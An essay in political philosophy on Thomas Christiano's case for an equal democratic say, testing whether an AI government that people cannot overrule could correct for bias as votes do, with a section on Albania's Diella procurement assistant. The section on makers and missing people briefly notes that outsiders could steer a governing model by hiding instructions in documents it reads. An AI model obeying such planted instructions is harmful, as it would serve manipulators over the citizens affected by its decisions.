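# Christiano's Three Interests Behind an Equal Democratic Say, and Whether AI Government Could Serve Them

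## What Christiano means by an equal say, and the question about AI

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher at the University of Arizona, studies what makes democracy a just way of making law. On the instrumental view, democracy is valuable for what it produces, such as fair laws and secure rights, and people would have reason to drop it if another system reliably produced more of the same. Christiano accepts that democracy has this kind of value, but he argues that giving each person an equal say in making the law is also just in itself, because of certain interests that every person has. He set out the argument in *The authority of democracy* (2004), an article in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, and developed it into a full theory in his book *The Constitution of Equality* (2008).

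Christiano and his critics discuss alternatives to democracy in which humans rule, such as autocracy or extra votes for an educated class. An AI system that made the law would instead take away everyone's say equally, and it might govern better than a parliament does. Whether Christiano's argument holds against AI government depends on what exactly a few of its ideas mean.

### Equal advancement of interests

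Christiano's theory starts from the principle of *equal advancement of interests*, which holds that society should advance everyone's well-being equally over their lives. "Interest" and "well-being" mean much the same thing here, and an interest is *fundamental* if a person is very unlikely to fare well at all without it.

In *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*, Mladenović (2015) explains how Christiano reaches the principle. People can recognize value, live by it and create it, as when they admire a landscape, choose to act well or make a work of art. Christiano calls this capacity authority in the realm of value. It gives people a dignity that forbids sacrificing them for the benefit of others, and since every person has it, all have the same moral status. A person's well-being consists in exercising this capacity happily, so someone who does good only under coercion does not fare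 well. Justice requires treating like cases alike, so if persons do not differ in any relevant way, it requires advancing everyone's well-being equally.

The premise about relevant differences is probably the weakest. Talents plainly differ, so Christiano applies the premise to people before adulthood, when differences in productive talent do not yet show. Mladenović counters with the example of a violinist who is rich and famous at five. He still lets the premise stand, and a defender of AI government could too, because equal advancement does not threaten that position. Estlund (2009), in *Debate*, observes that the principle is first a standard for outcomes rather than procedures. So far, it does not rule out a ruler that consults nobody but gets the distribution right.

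### Justice that people can see

Christiano's case against such a ruler begins with a second requirement, that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. He gives the example of a debtor who pays what he owes on the agreed day, straight into the creditor's bank account, and tells nobody. The creditor has so many transactions that day that he cannot pick out the payment, and he phones to ask for his money. If the debtor had instead handed him the cash in person, the creditor would have seen that he was paid. He gets the full sum in both cases, so the debtor does him justice in both. But Christiano counts the creditor's inability to see that he has received his due as a defect in the justice of the first transaction, and not merely as a nuisance to the creditor.

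This requirement is called *weak publicity* because it is mild. People must be able to see, with reasonable effort and ordinary abilities, whether they are being treated justly. They do not all have to notice it. They also do not have to share one theory of justice, as they would in the philosopher John Rawls's account. Equal advancement and weak publicity together give *public equality*, the principle that law and policy must treat people as equals in a way they can see is equal.

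The debtor example matters less to the argument than its place there suggests. Mladenović objects that justice between individuals doesn't require publicity and is sometimes better served without it. He borrows a case from the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in which someone believes that equality requires giving a large part of one's spare income to the very poor. She realizes that preaching this would put people off, so she recommends 10 percent in public and gives much more herself. She advances equality by concealing what she thinks it demands. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) largely concedes the point. He accepts that public equality need not regulate relations between friends, relatives and perhaps colleagues, who know a good deal about one another's interests. It applies to law and politics, where people deal with strangers.

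So the debtor example shows what it means to do justice invisibly, but it does not show that the invisibility is an injustice of the kind that matters for government. Another of Mladenović's examples comes closer to showing this. A court tries a person in his absence, without letting him see the evidence, and convicts him of an offence that he committed but cannot remember. The verdict is correct, but few people would think that is all that matters.

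### The facts of judgment

Christiano uses four *facts of judgment* to argue that citizens cannot tell, by inspecting the laws, whether those laws advance everyone's interests equally. If they could, weak publicity would be easy to satisfy, and a good autocrat could do so.

- Diversity: people differ in their natural talents and cultural surroundings, and so in what is good for them.
- Disagreement: they hold conflicting views about justice and the common good.
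- Fallibility: they make mistakes about other people's interests, above all those of strangers, and about their own.
- Cognitive bias: without intending to, they tilt their judgments about justice towards their own interests.

Christiano traces the bias to limited experience and powers of inference, so honest people have it as well as selfish ones. A nurse and a shopkeeper may both study a tax reform in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about whether it gives their interests equal weight, and they have no neutral measure to settle it. Christiano sees such disagreement as normal in politics, and it would remain so even if everyone accepted equal advancement as the goal.

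Christiano responds by looking for visible equality in how a society makes its laws. As a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, a citizen who cannot see that a scheme of distribution treats her as an equal can still see that she is treated as an equal by the process that created the scheme and could change or abolish it.

### The common world

The people who should share in that process are those who live in a *common world*, a society in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, describes this as an ideal type, a clear case to compare messier ones with. Modern states often come close to it because so much in them depends on a single system of legislation, courts, schools and public goods. He guesses that in many political societies 80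 to 90 percent of the population fit the definition. A shared culture or nationality is irrelevant. Even people who detest one another can live in a common world, as long as what happens to some keeps affecting the rest.

The idea of a common world matters because people who share one each have nearly everything at stake, so their stakes are roughly equal. Equal votes look less obviously fair when one person's whole life depends on a decision and another's hardly does. Christiano treats roughly equal stakes as sufficient but not necessary for democracy to be just in itself. The reviewer doubts that they should be needed, since people outside a powerful state's borders also suffer from the biases of those inside. That dispute is about who should have a vote, and it doesn't affect the case for a vote inside a common world.

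A common world also cannot be divided into shares. Income and land can be divided, but a country has one criminal code at a time and one set of limits on air pollution, and these apply to everyone in it. A citizen cannot rewrite her portion of the criminal code to suit her own view of justice. A society can, however, give people equal means of deciding what the common rules will be, and this is where a principle about well-being starts to lead to one about power.

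### What counts as an equal say

An *equal say* means equal votes in making the law, with equal opportunities to stand for office and to take part in discussion and bargaining. The bargaining condition covers the resources people use to make deals over policy, and Mladenović calls it somewhat controversial. Christiano also requires citizens to listen to one another and treat opposing views with respect, which no distribution of votes can guarantee. He limits what a majority may decide, too. If it takes the vote away from some citizens or violates the core of their freedom of conscience, it undermines the equality that gave its decisions authority.

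An equal vote is not enough either, because a say has to include some real prospect of making a difference. Christiano considers the persistent minority, a group of significant size that never or almost never gets its way because a larger bloc can always outvote it without compromising. Each member has one vote, like everyone else, but Christiano thinks their position violates public equality because in effect they lack the means to affect law and policy.

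Estlund objects that a society that chose its laws by flipping a coin would give everyone exactly the same influence, namely none. Christiano replies that it makes no sense to want a good spread equally without also thinking that more of it is better, so equality means equality at the highest level available. The exchange matters for AI because a government run by a machine could also leave all citizens equal in political power by giving them none. Estlund responds that three friends who hardly care which film they see might be content to draw lots, yet still insist that if they do vote, each gets one vote. If he is right that people can want an equal share of influence without wanting more of it, equality alone cannot explain why they should have any say at all.

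Christiano justifies an equal say by three fundamental interests that each person has. The first is in correcting for other people's cognitive biases, since others will tend to make laws that suit themselves if they make them alone. The second is in being at home in a shared world, where institutions make sense to them and leave room for their own plans. The third is in being recognized as an equal, someone whose interests count as much as anyone's and whose judgment others take seriously.

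### The test case

For the purpose of testing these claims, an *AI government* is an arrangement in which an AI system makes binding laws and people cannot vote on the laws, overrule the system or remove it. The test also assumes that its laws are better than those an elected legislature would make, in that they come closer to advancing everyone's interests equally. This stipulation, which is not a forecast, keeps the argument from becoming one about whether the system is competent or well-meaning, since an instrumentalist could reject a bad system as readily as Christiano could. The test does not assume that citizens can see that the laws are better. They remain diverse, fallible and biased, and would presumably still disagree about whether the laws were good.

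The closest case in the existing debate is an autocracy imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which people choose because it produces morally better results and which does produce them. In a passage that Mladenović quotes, Arneson asks what could show a commitment to justice more credibly than "actually doing justice over time". Christiano answers that people who accept the facts of disagreement and bias would have to conclude that such a regime was not taking the interests of the excluded into account. This is a strong reply to a human autocrat, but it is less clear how far it applies to a ruler that belongs to no class, family or party. According to the Notre Dame reviewer, Christiano rests part of his case on features of human nature and society so deep that philosophers need not worry much about worlds without them. A society under AI government would arguably lack some of those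 features, because its subjects would be human but its ruler would not.

Most current proposals for using AI in government fall outside the test case. Christiano requires only legislative authority to be democratic and lets experts hold other offices. He prefers representative to direct democracy partly because dividing intellectual labour gives everyone more control over their society, even though it makes power somewhat unequal. He also accepts unelected courts that can strike down legislation, provided they reliably block laws that violate public equality and let other laws stand, and he calls the value of such courts instrumental. By the same reasoning, an elected parliament could have an AI system draft bills, forecast their effects or run the tax office, and the main questions under Christiano's theory would be how well the system did the job and who could correct it. The difficulty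 starts when the system makes the law and the people cannot take that power back.

### A means to the interest, or part of it

We can then ask of each interest whether having a say is a means to fulfilling it or part of what fulfilling it consists in. An umbrella is a means to staying dry, so a raincoat will do instead. But choosing one's own moves is part of playing chess, so a stronger player who takes over the choosing does not give the other person a better game. If a say is only a means, an AI government might serve the interest in some other way, but if a say is part of the interest, better laws cannot replace it.

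Christiano leans towards the second answer, at least for public equality as a whole. In 2011 he wrote that democracy "just is a realization of public equality". Estlund instead reads the theory as requiring an equal role in politics because it indicates equal concern for everyone's interests, and one indicator can in principle replace another. Mladenović found support for both readings in the book. Christiano then admitted to some sloppiness and settled on the claim that, where people must make collectively binding decisions amid pervasive disagreement, democracy is the only *way of deciding* that publicly realizes equality. This leaves open how a vote relates to each individual interest, and the answer may well differ from one interest to another. Correcting for bias seems like a result that several methods might achieve, but recognition seems less like one.

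Even if having a say is part of an interest, it does not follow that people must have one whatever the consequences. Christiano draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's point that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. Pleasure may be an example, if a sadist's pleasure has no value at all. Christiano allows that non-democratic institutions can be justified where democracy would lead to a great deal of severe injustice and those institutions would do much better.

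## The interest in correcting for other people's cognitive biases

Of Christiano's three interests, the one in correcting for bias seems the most instrumental. Mladenović separates people's everyday interests, which differ and often conflict, from the fundamental interests that they all share. A person's everyday interests might include clean air, a decent pension and time off for religious festivals. Her interest in correcting for bias is fundamental because, whatever she needs from the law, she also needs some protection against lawmakers who misjudge those needs. Christiano takes this to support a claim against her fellow citizens that they give her judgment about justice the same weight as anyone else's when they decide how to arrange their shared life. She can't claim more weight than that, since her own judgment is biased too.

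### Assimilation and discounting

Christiano describes two ways people's judgments about justice come to favour themselves. In *assimilation*, people assume that others' interests are like their own. Someone who drives everywhere may sincerely believe that cutting a bus route will hardly hurt anyone, because it would hardly hurt her. In *discounting*, people feel harms to themselves more strongly than equal harms to others. The same driver may know exactly how a new runway affects the sleep of people under the flight path and still find the noise much worse when the planes pass over her own house.

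Neither bias is deliberate, so a society can't get rid of them by putting conscientious people in charge. Good information would correct assimilation, which is a mistake about what other people need, but not discounting, because a person can have all the facts about someone else's loss and still give it too little weight.

### How a vote corrects for them

A vote helps against assimilation because it lets each person press a view that others would misread and gives the others a reason to listen. A party that wants night-shift workers' support has to find out what they need, and they can vote against it if it guesses wrong. Mladenović notes that others will probably overlook the interests of people who cannot stand up for themselves.

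Equal votes help correct for people's tendency to discount the interests of others. If everyone cares a little too much about their own losses, and everyone has the same power, then no single group's bias decides the law. Estlund points out that even a well-run democracy will sometimes choose laws that fail to give everyone's interests equal regard. On his reading, democracy still passes Christiano's test because it does not seem biased against any particular set of interests.

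In an invented example, not Christiano's, three groups of equal size, A, B and C, must choose between two laws. Each group honestly tries to pick the law with the larger total gain for everyone, but both biases distort its sums. Assimilation makes it estimate another group's gain from a law as the average of that group's true gain and its own. Discounting then makes it multiply the estimate by 0.8. Suppose law X gives A a gain of 10 and B and C a gain of 2 each. A estimates B's and C's gains at 6 each, counts each as 4.8, and gives X a score of 10 + 4.8 + 4.8 = 19.6.

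| Choice | Law | True gains of A, B, C | True total | A's score | B's score and C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 10, 2, 2 | 14 | 19.6 | 8.4 |
| First | Y | 4, 7, 7 | 18 | 12.8 | 17 |
| Second | X | 5, 4, 4 | 13 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Second | Y | 0, 5, 5 | 10 | 4 | 11 |

Christiano's argument depends on cases like the first choice, where A would pick X if ruling alone, believing that X benefits everyone. B and C prefer Y, so a vote picks Y, which does more good in total and spreads it more equally.

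Assimilation causes A's error here. If A knew the true gains and only discounted them, it would score X at 13.2 and Y at 15.2, and it would choose Y without a vote. So B and C could have protected themselves by explaining their situation, if A had asked them and believed the answer. The vote matters because a ruler who needs nobody's support may neither ask them nor believe them.

In the second choice, voting makes things worse. Y takes everything from A and gives B and C one extra point each, so it is worse in total and less equal than X. But B and C narrowly prefer it, because they imagine that A gets 2.5 from Y when A gets nothing. Here too, they would prefer X if they knew A's real gains, scoring it at 11.2 and Y at 9. But they have a majority without A, so A's vote gives them no reason to find out. This is one cause of the problem of permanent minorities. It also helps explain why Christiano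 wants citizens to listen to one another as well as vote, since equal votes alone correct for bias only when different voters are biased in different directions.

### Evidence that people judge from their own position

Psychologists have studied something close to assimilation since the 1970s. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 percent of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33 percent, so both groups thought their own choice was the more common one. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated two of the original study's hypothetical scenarios with several thousand people in many countries and found a larger effect in both than the original study had.

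It is less obvious whether the effect is a bias. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that a person's own choice is evidence about what people choose, so someone who knows nothing else about a population would be right to generalize from it. But Krueger and Clement (1994) found in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* that people generalized from their own responses more than the statistics warranted, even after the researchers had explained the bias to them. This supports Christiano's argument because it suggests that a warning alone would not remove a ruling group's bias. The support is indirect, because the studies measure guesses about what others would choose or say, whereas a lawmaker has to judge what is good for them.

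A bargaining experiment bears more directly on judgments about justice. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had one play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The students guessed what the judge had awarded, then tried to negotiate a settlement. Some learned their role before reading the file and others afterwards. When they learned it beforehand, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by about $18,500 on average, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed to settle. Everyone read the same file, so the bias must have come from how they read it. The students had held their roles for only a few minutes, whereas a citizen's position in society may shape how she reads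 evidence for decades.

The evidence for discounting is weaker. In *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making*, Crockett and colleagues (2014) let volunteers earn money by accepting painful electric shocks for either themselves or an anonymous stranger. On average, the volunteers demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, the reverse of what discounting predicts. Perhaps people take special care when they know exactly what the harm is and that they alone will have caused it. A voter who supports a tax reform doesn't know exactly what harm it will do and wouldn't be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that discounting is not a fixed feature of how people weigh harm, and Christiano's case is safer if it rests mainly on assimilation and the biased reading of evidence.

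### Voters who mean well

Voters often seem to care about more than their own finances. Using surveys of American voters, Kinder and Kiewiet found in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) that people's votes followed their view of the national economy much more closely than their own economic troubles. Ingham and Wiens report in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021) that the philosopher Jason Brennan also thinks voters are not, on average, self-interested. If so, it may seem that nobody needs protection from their fellow citizens' bias.

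Christiano can accept all of this, because his claim concerns what people believe the general good to be. A farmer might vote for farm subsidies because she thinks a country must be able to feed itself. She votes for the general good as she sees it, and a survey would correctly record her as public-spirited, but her idea of the general good still happens to favour farmers. Likewise, the students who misjudged the lawsuit sincerely reported what they thought the judge would do.

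Other evidence is harder to accommodate. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, compared people's circumstances with their opinions in a 1976 American election survey. People's own insurance situation, for instance, was a poor predictor of whether they supported national health insurance. Ideology, party loyalty and racial attitudes predicted opinions much better. This counts against unintended bias as well as deliberate selfishness, since either one should make opinions line up with interests. Opinions do follow interests in some cases where the stakes are plain and personal. Smokers, for example, oppose cigarette taxes more than other people do.

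The best defence of Christiano is probably that such surveys measure interests too narrowly. They record whether someone lacks insurance or has lost a job, but a person's interests also include her standing, her way of life and the fortunes of the people she identifies with. Racial attitudes and party loyalty may themselves reflect a bias towards one's own group. This defence makes the theory harder to test, because almost any pattern of opinion will fit some interest if interests are defined broadly enough. It also changes the claim slightly, from bias in favour of oneself to bias in favour of people like oneself. The revised claim is still enough for Christiano's purpose, as long as some citizens belong to groups unlike the lawmakers.

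### Why not choose better voters?

If citizens misjudge one another's interests, a society might try to correct for this through *epistocracy*, which is rule by those judged more likely to decide correctly. Its defenders usually want to restrict the vote to people who can show political knowledge, or to give such people more votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed for the educated.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund raises what is now called the demographic objection. He grants that education helps people rule more wisely, but the educated may not rule more wisely than everyone else, because they may also share features that damage their judgment. For example, if the people who seek education are more racist than others, even after receiving it, their racism could cancel the benefit of what they learned. Estlund thinks this problem could remain even if a group of educated voters were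 chosen to match the population in race, class and gender, because the group could still differ from the population in ways that nobody can measure or has thought of. He doesn't claim that it would. But in his theory, people may exercise power over others only on grounds that no reasonable person could reject, and he thinks a reasonable person could reject this arrangement merely on the suspicion that such differences exist.

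He also treats bias in one's own favour as a special case of this objection. If the privileged voters were a large enough random sample of the population, their bias towards themselves would do no particular harm, because it would favour everybody's interests in the right proportions. It does harm when the voters' interests are unrepresentative. If the educated voters are mostly rich, they will make laws that suit the rich, even if none of them is more biased than anyone else.

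Ingham and Wiens turn the objection into a general argument about selection. They reconstruct the case for epistocracy as a short inference:

1. Competence, measured by some test, increases a person's chance of voting correctly.
2. So competent people are more likely to vote correctly than incompetent people.
3. An epistocracy has a larger share of competent voters than a democracy.
4. So the average voter in an epistocracy is more likely to vote correctly.

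They accept the opening premise but reject the step from it to the claim about competent people. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. Similarly, whatever makes some people competent may also make them worse voters.

Political information offers a plausible case. A single vote almost never changes an election, so most people have little reason to study the candidates. Those who do may enjoy confirming what they already believe or want ammunition for arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 500 partisans like this and 500 apathetic citizens. Knowledge raises everyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points, from 35 to 45 percent for partisans and from 60 to 70 percent for the apathetic. If 400 partisans and 50 apathetic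 citizens pass a knowledge test, about 48 percent of those who pass will vote correctly, compared with 52 percent of the whole population, even though knowledge improved the chances of everyone who passed.

Nobody in such a case has to be prejudiced or selfish. In another of Ingham and Wiens's cases, a racial majority has better access to university and so passes a competence test more often. Minority voters distrust one of the two parties because it has a history of encouraging racial division. If the other party happens to have the better policies this time, minority voters will tend to choose correctly and the graduates will do worse, even though the minority voters' distrust has nothing to do with those policies.

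In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Brennan replies that the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions. According to Ingham and Wiens, he takes self-interested voting to be the most likely way an epistocracy would favour the advantaged, then denies that voters are self-interested on average. But people can bias a decision without being selfish, as Ingham and Wiens's cases show and Christiano's account of bias would lead us to expect. Brennan also suggests a "simulated oracle", which would use survey data to calculate how people would vote if they all had full political knowledge but the public's demographic make-up stayed the same. Ingham and Wiens object that the calculation can adjust only for traits the survey records. It could miss others, such as ambition, personality and a taste for political argument, that might explain both why some people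 are knowledgeable and how they vote.

The argument doesn't condemn every use of experts. Engineers differ from other people in many ways, but those differences either have little effect on which of two bridge designs they judge safer or, like conflicts of interest, can be screened for by a selection panel. In politics, a person's background affects which answers she thinks are right, and there are no agreed answers to check hers against.

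Another argument against epistocracy is closer to assimilation because it concerns what the rulers know. Gibbons (2022) reports in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* that the philosopher María Pía Méndez argues that a well-informed but homogeneous group of rulers would have no reliable way of knowing what less informed citizens prefer. Such rulers could pass any test of economics or civics and still not know what it is like for those citizens to live under their laws.

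### The same doubt about democracy

Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect the average voter in an epistocracy to do better, though they don't claim she would do worse. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that the same reasoning counts against democracy. Less informed citizens may also have traits that distort their judgment, and the diverse electorate that some theorists expect to decide better because of its diversity may also be polarized. If people lived under an epistocracy and somebody proposed universal suffrage, they would have no reason to expect better decisions from the newly enfranchised. Gibbons also applies this argument to reforms within democracies, such as giving young people more political power in the hope of better long-term policy.

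His argument also bears on the idea that each person is the best judge of her own interests. A tenant can know that her rent is too high without knowing whether rent control would help her. Estlund had already made a related concession. He imagines someone defending votes for rural people on the ground that they have special insight into rural life, and replies that living in the country might also bring limitations that outweigh this insight. He concludes that claims about who judges better cannot justify equal voting any more than they can justify unequal voting.

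Christiano's claim about bias concerns whose interests mistakes will damage. A system can have a good average record while making nearly all its mistakes at the expense of the same people. A voter who is wrong about rent control can still make it politically risky for a government to neglect tenants. Gibbons's reasoning would seriously weaken the broader claim that democracies make more correct decisions, but it leaves this function of the vote largely intact. It does show that Christiano cannot assume that adding voters improves the laws overall.

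A lottery is more of a problem for him. Ingham and Wiens discuss a proposal by the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, in which a random sample of citizens prepares for each election and only they may vote. They point out that their objection doesn't apply to this version if everyone selected takes part and nobody has to pass a test at the end, because the voters then differ from the public only in being better prepared. By Estlund's reasoning, the lottery would also balance the voters' biases, even though nearly everyone else would have no vote in that election. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have about five members in a sample of 500, who could explain what the others had misread.

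Christiano could reply that the interest belongs to each person, whereas a sample protects kinds of people. Someone with an unusual combination of needs, say a deaf farmer who belongs to a small religious sect, can't rely on five strangers to notice what a law would do to her. But she can't rely on her single vote in an electorate of millions either, and a right to give evidence to the sample might serve her better. The need to correct for bias therefore gives her a strong claim to have some lawmakers who share her interests and to be heard by those who make the law, but a weaker claim to a vote of her own.

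## Whether an AI government could correct for bias without giving people votes

The deaf farmer in a small religious sect could expect little from her single vote or from a random sample of 500 citizens, but an AI government might serve her better. It could question her at length about her work, her hearing and her faith, do the same with every other citizen, and use all the answers in drafting a law, which no parliament has time to do. In the test case, the system's laws are by assumption better overall than a legislature's, but she also needs some assurance that its mistakes won't mostly harm people like her.

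### The case for an impartial machine

Defenders of AI government can respond to both of the human biases that Christiano describes. A system with no income, home region or family has no losses of its own, so it need not discount other people's gains, and its makers could have it count them all at full weight. It could also avoid assimilation, because a system that draws on medical records, tax records and conversations with millions of people would not have to guess what a night-shift worker needs.

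The invented example of groups A, B and C shows what this could add. The groups had to choose between laws X and Y on two occasions, and each group misjudged what the others would gain. A system with accurate figures for the gains would weight them equally and add them up. In the first choice, the totals are 14 for X and 18 for Y, so the system picks Y, as the voters did. In the second, they are 13 for X and 10 for Y, so it picks X, which protects A even though A has no vote and no allies. When the groups voted on the second choice, B and C outvoted A and left A with nothing.

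Some experiments suggest that *language models*, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, can represent individuals' views. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2024) reviews several. In one, Fish and colleagues collected statements and opinions from participants, then prompted GPT-4 to write new statements and predict how each participant would judge them. Of the people shown the results, 84 percent said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, aiming to have the models stand in for them in collective decisions.

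Lazar and Manuali doubt that the 84 percent would hold if a real law depended on the statements, since people would then read them more critically. The participants might also have preferred a different set of statements that they weren't shown. Lazar and Manuali also thought it infeasible to build models that stand in for voters and reliably track each person's judgments. They were judging the models of 2024, and better models may have weakened this objection.

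### Predicting votes and knowing interests

A system that perfectly predicted how A, B and C would vote and counted the predictions would not be the impartial system in the example. It would pick Y both times, and A would lose everything in the second choice, as before. Whether or not acting on a predicted vote respects the voter, the prediction contains the same bias as the vote. To do better than a vote, the system has to estimate what is good for people, which sometimes means contradicting what they say.

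Estimates of that sort are much harder to test. Researchers can compare a predicted vote with a real one, or ask people whether a statement captures their view, but they have no similar record of how much a pension reform adds to someone's life as a whole. The person's own opinion is evidence, but she may be wrong about the reform's effects, as a tenant may be wrong about rent control. The more the system is supposed to know about people's interests that they don't, the less their agreement or disagreement shows whether it has succeeded.

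### What the system should count

Someone also has to decide what counts as a gain. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science determines which goal a system for governing society should optimize. They add that a data-driven approach tends to overemphasize what it can measure, at the expense of things like friendship, trust and freedom. A planning system could calculate to the minute how much time a new road would save commuters, but it would have more trouble quantifying what a village loses when the road cuts it in half. If it counts the time saved but not the harm to the village, it will keep favouring commuters, even without any hostility towards villagers.

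Even a system that knew every gain would have to decide how to weigh the total against equality. Suppose law X gives A a gain of 12 and B and C a gain of 3 each, while law Y gives A 5 and B and C 6 each. X has the larger total, 18 against 17, but Y spreads its gains much more evenly. A system that maximizes the total picks X, and one that gives priority to equality picks Y, though both count a one-point gain the same whoever receives it. This problem did not arise in the earlier example because the law with the larger total was also the more equal one in both choices.

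Christiano's principle of equal advancement would favour Y here, other things being equal. But he expects people who accept the principle to go on disagreeing about what it requires, and many citizens do not accept it. Whoever chose the system's goal would be deciding a question of justice for everyone, and would have the same tendency to favour their own interests that the system was meant to remove. Letting the system choose would not avoid this problem, because it would have to learn how to choose from examples and corrections that people had supplied.

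### Makers and missing people

Lazar and Manuali cite several studies, published between 2022 and 2025, that document political biases in language models. They expect such biases to interfere even with tasks that ought to be neutral, such as summarizing the public's responses to a government consultation. The people who make a model influence it by choosing its training data, rewarding some answers over others and writing its instructions. Outsiders can influence it too, for example by hiding instructions in the documents it reads. Lazar and Manuali note that the incentive to do this would grow with the stakes, and the stakes would be very high if the model controlled a country's laws.

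The demographic objection to epistocracy also applies to the people who build an AI government. They would presumably be hired for their technical skill, and people with that skill may share other traits that distort their judgment of what a good law is. An educated electorate with the same problem would at least contain thousands or millions of people who disagree with one another. The builders might number a few hundred, and their choices would affect every law.

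Equal votes are also useful because different voters' biases tend to cancel out, which can't happen with a single system. Lazar and Manuali make this point about civil servants who summarize consultations. Each official can read only so much, so over many cases their biases tend to cancel out, whereas one model can read everything and carry the same bias into all of it. A government could compare several systems from rival makers, which would help if their errors were independent. But systems trained on similar text by people with similar education might well make the same mistakes.

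Unequal accuracy can do harm even when the system's makers are completely fair. Suppose the system has exact information about A's gains but little information about B and C, perhaps because they seldom use the services that collect it. It partly assumes that they resemble A, so its estimate of each one's gains lies 20 percent of the way from the true figure to A's. It still gives everyone equal weight. The table compares this system with the vote and with a system that makes no errors.

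| Choice | True gains of A, B, C | Result of the vote | Accurate system | System that knows A best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X: 10, 2, 2; Y: 4, 7, 7 | Y | Y (18 against 14) | X (17.2 against 16.8) |
| Second | X: 5, 4, 4; Y: 0, 5, 5 | Y | X (13 against 10) | X (13.4 against 8) |

The less accurate system now makes one mistake, as the vote does, but its mistake harms B and C. The error amounts to a mild form of assimilation. The human groups in the example moved their estimates 50 percent of the way towards their own gains, and B and C could still block X by voting. Here a shift of about 18 percent is enough to make the system choose X, because no one else's error offsets it and B and C have no votes.

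Research on how language models handle text has found something like this. Lazar and Manuali report that models summarizing many documents tend to keep the points that come up most often and lose rare ones that matter more. Such a summary could leave out the few people who explain that a policy will seriously harm them. When researchers used models to analyse public comments on AI policy invited by an American government agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. The research dates from 2023, and later models may make fewer such errors. But unusual lives will always be rarer in the data than ordinary ones, so the deaf farmer would be among the people the system was most likely to misjudge, unless it interviewed her and interpreted her answers correctly.

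A defender of AI government can fairly reply that developers can measure a model's errors and retrain it, while nobody can retrain an electorate. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that one reason to hold models to a higher standard than human officials is that we can intervene in them directly. This is a real advantage when people can detect the error, for example by rereading a comment that a summary misstated. The advantage is smaller when a model misestimates how a law affects people's lives, because the developers would need to know the true figure to see that the estimate was wrong.

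### Diella

Albania has tried, on a small scale, the idea that a machine without interests can be trusted where people can't. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI assistant called Diella as his minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started earlier that year on the government's online services platform. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek report on the appointment, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government gave no details about human oversight or the risk of manipulation. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes his reasoning that Diella "has no personal interests". The opposition called the move ridiculous and unconstitutional.

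Diella's role seems to have been much smaller than Rama's announcement implied. MIR Online notes that Diella would not take over procurement entirely. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a notice from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister set a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into procurement, so most of that work still lay ahead when she spoke. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports him saying that, contrary to the original plan, people with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it manually. He expected losing bidders to want to go through every page themselves before believing that the winners deserved to win.

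The agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), an EFE news agency report that ABC Color published a year after the appointment. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds an allegation of cooperation with a criminal group. The journalist Sula had already called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026). These allegations are against people and do not show that the software has favoured any bidder.

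Still, the case shows that a machine's lack of personal interests does not guarantee a fair result. The officials who write a tender's requirements, supply the documents and maintain the software do have interests, and a system that applied its criteria impartially could still favor a company if someone had written the criteria to suit it. Albania is also far from the test case, because its government can change Diella's role or abolish it. Rama's promise of manual checks is an example of people using that power.

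### Lazar and Manuali's wider objection

Lazar and Manuali would object to automating democracy even if the technology worked well. They think democratic procedures have value apart from their results, because they affirm citizens' equal standing, give citizens the power to authorize those who govern and hold them to account, and let people exercise civic virtue by taking part. They also point to practical benefits, since voting gives losers a reason to accept defeat and encourages compromise, argument with opponents can change people's minds, and a diverse public pools what it knows. They conclude that language models should not take over the parts of democracy that have value in themselves, or replace fair procedures for settling conflicts of interest. They are much more open to using models outside formal decision-making, for example to moderate online discussion or to explain government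 services to people who struggle with the national language.

Much of this has little to do with bias. Taking part in politics may make a citizen a better person, but it does not stop others from misjudging her needs. Someone who values the vote only as a means to good laws will also deny that it has this other kind of value, so the argument needs support from Christiano's remaining interests.

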